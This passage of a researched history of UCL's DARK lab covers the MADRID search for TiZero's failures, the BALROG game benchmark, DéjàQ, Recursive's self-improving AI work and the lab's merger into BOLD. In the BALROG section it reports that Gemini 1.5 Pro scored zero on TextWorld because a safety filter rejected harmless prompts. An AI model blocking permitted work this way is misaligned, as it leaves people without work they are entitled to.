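MADRID looks for starting positions in which TiZero does worse than another team would. It estimates regret by comparing TiZero with 51 other teams (three simple programmed bots and 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training). The estimated regret is 1 if a comparison team scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero cannot score against itself.

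A plain search for high regret might keep finding the same mistake, so MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is and stores the highest-regret position it has found in each cell for each comparison team. It repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and tests the result. The new position replaces the one stored in its cell if its regret is higher.

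In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and its defenders could not stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

TiZero was still stronger than the comparison teams on random positions. Some of the positions that MADRID found may be rare in real matches, so the experiment shows that TiZero has these faults but not how many games they would make it lose. Samvelyan and colleagues left fixing them to later work.

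The chapter on MADRID in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) ends with the question of whether a similar search for varied failures could test systems that affect billions of people. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project, applied this kind of search to language models.

### Language models as game players

By 2024 the lab was also testing language models in the kinds of games it had started with. The *BALROG* team, led by Davide Paglieri and Bartłomiej Cupiał, combined MiniHack and the full game of NetHack with four other environments:

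- BabyAI gives instructions such as going to a ball and then picking up a key.
- Crafter is a small survival game similar to Minecraft.
- TextWorld describes rooms and objects entirely in words.
- Baba Is AI has puzzles in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around.

At each step, the model receives a description of its situation and recent history and outputs an action in words. Scores run from 0 to 100. BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack give 100 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, while the other three give credit for partial progress. For NetHack, the team replaced the game's own points with a measure based on the dungeon and experience levels the player reaches.

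Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the original 2024 tests, at 32.6%, followed by GPT-4o at 32.3%. The best model on NetHack, o1-preview, scored about 1.5%. Adding a picture of the game lowered GPT-4o's average to 22.6% but raised Claude's slightly. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 0% on TextWorld because Google's safety filter rejected the prompts, which were harmless.

The models already had much of the outside knowledge that Rocktäschel had wanted agents to bring into games, but it did not reliably affect how they played. GPT-4o, for example, often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, even though it correctly described such food as very dangerous when the researchers asked it separately.

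The NetHack score is now out of date because GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026, though not under BALROG's rules. On ARC-AGI-3, another test made of interactive games, the model needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. BALROG is still in use, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has students build their own agents for it.

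### Training agents to plan, and making new problems

Progress on BALROG was slow at first. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) reported that models that reason at length before answering had done very well on single questions, but by September 2025 had made only marginal gains on BALROG's games. More reasoning does not always help in a long game, because it uses computing power at every step and an agent that keeps changing its plan may never finish one.

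The researchers therefore trained language-model agents to decide for themselves when to plan. In their framework, a new plan is worth making only if

expected improvement > computing cost + harm from changing plans too often

The trained agents made a plan, carried it out and replaced it only when necessary. They did better than agents that did not plan.

*DéjàQ* (2026) returned to the choice of training data, now for reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. One language model both solves the problems and helps write new ones. The method starts with an ordinary set of problems, sorted into categories. It repeatedly picks a problem that has been useful for training and a category with too few good problems, and the model rewrites the problem to fit that category.

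At the same time, reinforcement learning trains the model on the growing collection. The model tries each problem several times and earns reward mainly for correct answers. Problems score highly if they are hard for the model but still solvable, so the collection changes as the model improves. Badly written or impossible problems tend to score low and drop out.

Much of DéjàQ comes from the lab's earlier research. ACCEL also made new levels by editing useful old ones, and MADRID also used separate cells to keep its collection varied. DéjàQ comes close to the outer loop that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, because its training data do not stay fixed. But it works only on tasks with answers that a program can check, which excludes many of the things people would ask of a virtual assistant.

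## Leaders, doctoral students and the merger into BOLD, 2019 to 2026

In 2022, the year the lab turned to language models, both of its leaders left Facebook. Rocktäschel left in April and started at Google DeepMind in May. Grefenstette went to Cohere, a company that develops language models for businesses. Both kept their positions at UCL.

### The leaders' jobs in industry

Cohere hired Grefenstette as Head of Machine Learning, along with Phil Blunsom, one of his co-founders at Dark Blue Labs, as chief scientist. According to Plushcap's *Announcing Cohere London*, a summary of the company's own post, Grefenstette was to lead the core machine-learning teams and improve Cohere's platform, while Blunsom was to drive research aimed at products.

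By September 2023 Grefenstette was back at Google DeepMind, which he had left in 2018. That month he advertised jobs there working on increasingly autonomous assistants. In March 2025 he advertised a post in DeepMind's autonomous assistants team, which he called "our team", and in July he was looking for researchers to build open-ended agents that would help people rather than replace them. His Bluesky profile gives his title as Director of Research, but the notices don't show whether he ran the team.

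Throughout these moves, Grefenstette used his honorary title mainly to supervise students at UCL, while Rocktäschel ran the lab. Kirk and Laura Ruis, for example, each named both men as their doctoral supervisors.

In February 2026 the UCL DARK Lab also had two honorary lecturers, Roberta Raileanu and Jack Parker-Holder, who both had earlier ties to the group. Raileanu had co-authored the NetHack Learning Environment paper, and Rocktäschel had examined her doctorate at New York University in 2021. Parker-Holder was a lead author on the ACCEL paper. Three of the four people the lab listed as faculty had honorary titles.

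Rocktäschel's two jobs were closer in subject than Grefenstette's. According to his CV, he led DeepMind's open-endedness team from the day he arrived. He became a director and principal scientist there in November 2024. UCL made him a full professor in October 2023, and the following year he designed a course there called Open-Endedness and General Intelligence.

While he held both posts, he gave a talk whose three subjects, according to Imperial College London's *I-X Seminar*, were agents that set their own problems and goals, large world models, and language models that can improve themselves. A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to each action, so an agent can train in the predicted environment. The lab's earlier methods needed a hand-programmed level generator, such as NetHack's, but a good enough world model could supply an endless range of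 training environments without one.

### Recursive

Rocktäschel had left DeepMind by the spring of 2026 to help found Recursive Superintelligence, a company now usually called Recursive. The exact date is unclear because a copy of his CV from April still listed his DeepMind job as current, while Pratty (2026), in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*, described him on 20 April as a former DeepMind scientist. If the company was four months old by then, its founders incorporated it around December 2025.

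The April report, which relied on the Financial Times, put the company's value at $4 billion. In May, Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reported that the company had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, and named Rocktäschel as a co-founder. Google's venture capital arm, GV, led the investment with the American firm Greycroft, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. The company had fewer than 30 staff.

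Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, is chief executive. The eight founders also include Jeff Clune, Josh Tobin and Tim Shi, who came from OpenAI, and Yuandong Tian, from Meta. Many of them specialise in open-endedness, according to *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

The company is pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes better AI, which in turn makes better AI. Recursive's home page compares this with biological and cultural evolution, which both accumulate "an archive of interestingly different discoveries" and make new ones from old. The company intends to automate AI research first and other sciences later, and promises to prioritize safety throughout.

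Rocktäschel's students had worked with small archives of this kind, such as MADRID's collection of football positions. Recursive wants to do something similar with research ideas, but testing an idea may require an expensive experiment, whereas a program can measure regret in a football game within seconds.

According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, he begins his case for the company with the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb and connect it. He sees automating the scientific method as a way past it.

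Other researchers told the New York Times in May that the technology was a long way from working without people, who still had to supply the new ideas. Socher expected the work to take years. Recursive has since automated a fair amount of it. By July its system had set records on three benchmarks, including NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One of the records it beat had come from two years of human effort, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). The $410 million is for running Recursive's research system on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

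In the autumn the company released Flint, a language model for writing code on a laptop. It has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token, which makes it fast. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, an automated system proposed ideas, ran the experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. For example, the system chose Flint's architecture this way, then found how to store its parameters in less memory. It contributed to nearly every part of the model, but people still worked alongside agents on the small team that built Flint in under four months. The company describes Flint as the starting point for its goal of a research process that improves with each model.

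In his biography for London Tech Week in June 2026, Rocktäschel introduced himself as a UCL professor and the head of DARK. He listed recursive self-improvement among his research subjects but did not mention the company he had co-founded to pursue it.

### The doctoral students

On its website, the lab listed its own doctoral students separately from visitors and from affiliated students, whom it shared with other supervisors. The table follows the February 2026 copy of the site.

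| Start | The lab's own students | Affiliated and visiting students |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Minqi Jiang | – |
| 2020 | Zhengyao Jiang, Robert Kirk, Mikayel Samvelyan | – |
| 2021 | Akbir Khan, Laura Ruis, Yingchen Xu | – |
| 2022 | – | Jonathan Cook, Sam Coward |
| 2023 | Davide Paglieri | Nathan Herr |
| 2024 | – | Ahmet Güzel |
| 2025 | – | Ross Murphy, Bartłomiej Cupiał (visiting) |

In his CV, Rocktäschel dates his supervision of Cook and Coward from 2023 and of Herr from 2025. These may be the years he began supervising them rather than the years they started their doctorates.

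Seven of the lab's eight own doctoral students had started by the end of 2021. Only Paglieri started later, and most of the new doctoral students after 2021 were shared. Cook and Coward, for instance, were at Oxford, where Jakob Foerster also supervised them. Rocktäschel's move to DeepMind may have left him less time for students of his own, but an outside job can't be the whole explanation, because he also worked for Facebook when he took on the first seven.

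There were far more master's students. The February 2026 copy lists nine current and 24 former. Cook had been one of the lab's master's students before his doctorate.

Five of the doctoral students had finished by early 2026:

- Minqi Jiang, who finished in 2023, became a research scientist at Google DeepMind.
- Samvelyan took the same kind of job there in 2024.
- Zhengyao Jiang, also 2024, co-founded the start-up Weco AI and became its chief executive.
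- Kirk went in 2025 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.
- Khan joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as a member of technical staff in 2025.

These were their first destinations, and some of the five may have moved since. None went straight into a university post, unlike Pasquale Minervini, the only former research fellow listed on the site, who joined the faculty at Edinburgh.

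Some master's students followed the same routes. Dominik Schmidt became a research engineer at Weco AI, and Alexandra Souly joined the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The site lists a next step for 14 of the 24 former master's students, and five of those 14 went on to doctorates. The other ten may include people who did less well or never reported what they did next, so the list probably makes the lab's outcomes look slightly better than they were.

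### Doctorates shared with companies

In a joint doctorate, the university registers the student and awards the degree, while a company contributes some mix of money, computing power and supervision. Minqi Jiang's doctorate is the clearest example at DARK, because Facebook supported him and employed his UCL supervisor. It is unclear how UCL and Facebook split his costs.

Khan, Kirk and Ruis did their doctorates through the publicly funded training programme in Foundational AI. It is not clear who paid for the lab's other four students. Ruis, though publicly funded, worked part-time at Cohere during her doctorate and also spent time at FAIR and Google.

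Her study of the training documents behind a model's answers benefited from such access. The study required both the model's parameters and a sample of its training text, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders. The larger of the two Cohere models was also far bigger than most university groups could train. An academic without a contact at a company could have studied a smaller open model, but would not have known whether the result held for a commercial one.

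Grefenstette was Cohere's Head of Machine Learning when Ruis tested models on implied meaning in 2022, but the developers' unpublished training methods still limited what her team could conclude. His students were also testing his employer's products against a competitor's. There is no sign that this biased the result, since OpenAI's GPT-4 came out ahead.

Students also depended on where their supervisors worked. When Rocktäschel and Grefenstette left Facebook for two of its competitors in 2022, their student Minqi Jiang had about a year left in a doctorate that Facebook had supported. He still finished in 2023 and joined DeepMind, where Rocktäschel worked. His supervisor's contacts may have helped him get the job, DeepMind may have gained a recruit whom UCL and Facebook had trained, or both.

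Credit is harder to assign, because researchers with two affiliations usually don't state which employer paid for which hours or whose computers ran the experiments. In 2024 Rocktäschel shared in two best paper awards at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, one for the lab's study of debate and the other for Genie, a world model from Google DeepMind. His London Tech Week biography mentions the awards together as recognition of his research, which is fair to him but doesn't show what UCL contributed.

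On this evidence, the students benefited from the arrangement. They got access to models and colleagues that UCL alone could not have given them, and those who finished found good jobs. The arrangement disadvantaged outsiders more, because they could not always check how a company had trained its models or judge how much the university lab had achieved by itself.

### The merger into BOLD

On 23 June 2026 the British government announced two new university AI laboratories. One was BOLD, with Oxford as its host and UCL and Imperial College London as partners. UCL was to lead the other, SOFAIR, under David Barber, who had directed the UCL Centre for Artificial Intelligence when it opened.

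The original plan was for one laboratory with £40 million. UKRI, the national funding body for research, decided to fund two instead and raised the total to as much as £60 million over six years. According to Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, BOLD's share is £30 million. Each laboratory was to get about £8 million at first, and the rest depended on an assessment in autumn 2026. The outcome of that assessment is unclear.

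BOLD combined five research groups:

- FLAIR, Foerster's group at Oxford
- WhiRL, Shimon Whiteson's group at Oxford
- DARK
- AIRL, Antoine Cully's robotics group at Imperial
- LASP, Laura Toni's group at UCL

Several of these people had worked together for years. Rocktäschel had been a postdoctoral researcher under Whiteson, and Foerster had written papers with the lab and shared two doctoral students with it.

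Foerster is BOLD's founding director. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* lists Rocktäschel, Toni, Cully and Oxford's Ani Calinescu among the core members of the leadership team. It does not mention Grefenstette.

BOLD's leaders justify the merger by arguing that a group under one professor is too small for the questions that now matter in AI. They believe larger teams with shared computers could combine academic openness with the pace of an industrial lab. Rocktäschel, who had made a similar complaint years earlier, welcomed BOLD as a lab that "equips academics with the resources" to rebuild AI technology.

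BOLD's research programme has three pillars. The first, "beyond backpropagation", is the search for training methods that need less memory, computing power and energy than backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network. Backpropagation starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each parameter contributed. It normally requires storing the network's intermediate results until this is done, which takes a lot of memory.

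The second pillar, the closest of the three to Rocktäschel's recent interests, covers AI that works with people, including "co-scientists" that suggest hypotheses and help to test them. The third, which suits Cully's group, covers robots that learn from little data with only the computing power they can carry. Both university announcements present BOLD as an alternative to training ever-larger networks on ever more data, and Imperial's describes tools that go beyond language models. This was a change of direction for DARK, which had spent four years on language models.

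In its first phase, BOLD plans to recruit 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students. The fellowships are for senior researchers with a strong independent record. UKRI's grant includes £2 million for at least ten doctoral students, and companies are also paying for some student places. One of these companies is Iconic, an entertainment company whose chief scientist, Borja Gonzalez Leon, had Rocktäschel as an examiner for his doctorate in 2024.

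BOLD therefore still depends on industry, though the dependence is spread over more companies. Nvidia has given the teams behind BOLD grants, computing power and engineering support. AMD has signed a memorandum of understanding to provide computing power as well, though an AMD executive spoke more cautiously of "exploring" this. Both companies have also invested in Recursive, Rocktäschel's other new venture, whose agreement with Amazon alone is worth roughly ten times BOLD's public funding. BOLD has committed to publishing its models, training software and evaluation data, which would make its work easier to check than much of what DARK did with companies.

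The University of Oxford wrote in June that the academic leaders of the five groups would "combine their individual labs" and run BOLD as a single entity, which could have left DARK as a named team within it. BOLD's own announcement used the word "sunsetting", which means winding the groups down. These descriptions can both be true if the people stay and the separate labs close. Rocktäschel still called himself DARK's principal investigator in a June biography, but speakers usually supply such texts in advance, so it doesn't settle whether DARK still existed as a team.

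In February 2026 the lab listed Ruis, Xu and Paglieri as its own current doctoral students, along with the five affiliated students and Cupiał. Doctoral students are registered with a university rather than a research group, so the merger need not have interrupted anyone's degree. Cook and Coward probably noticed the least change, since Foerster already supervised them at Oxford. It is not publicly known whether the UCL students joined BOLD, or who supervises them now that Rocktäschel also has a company.
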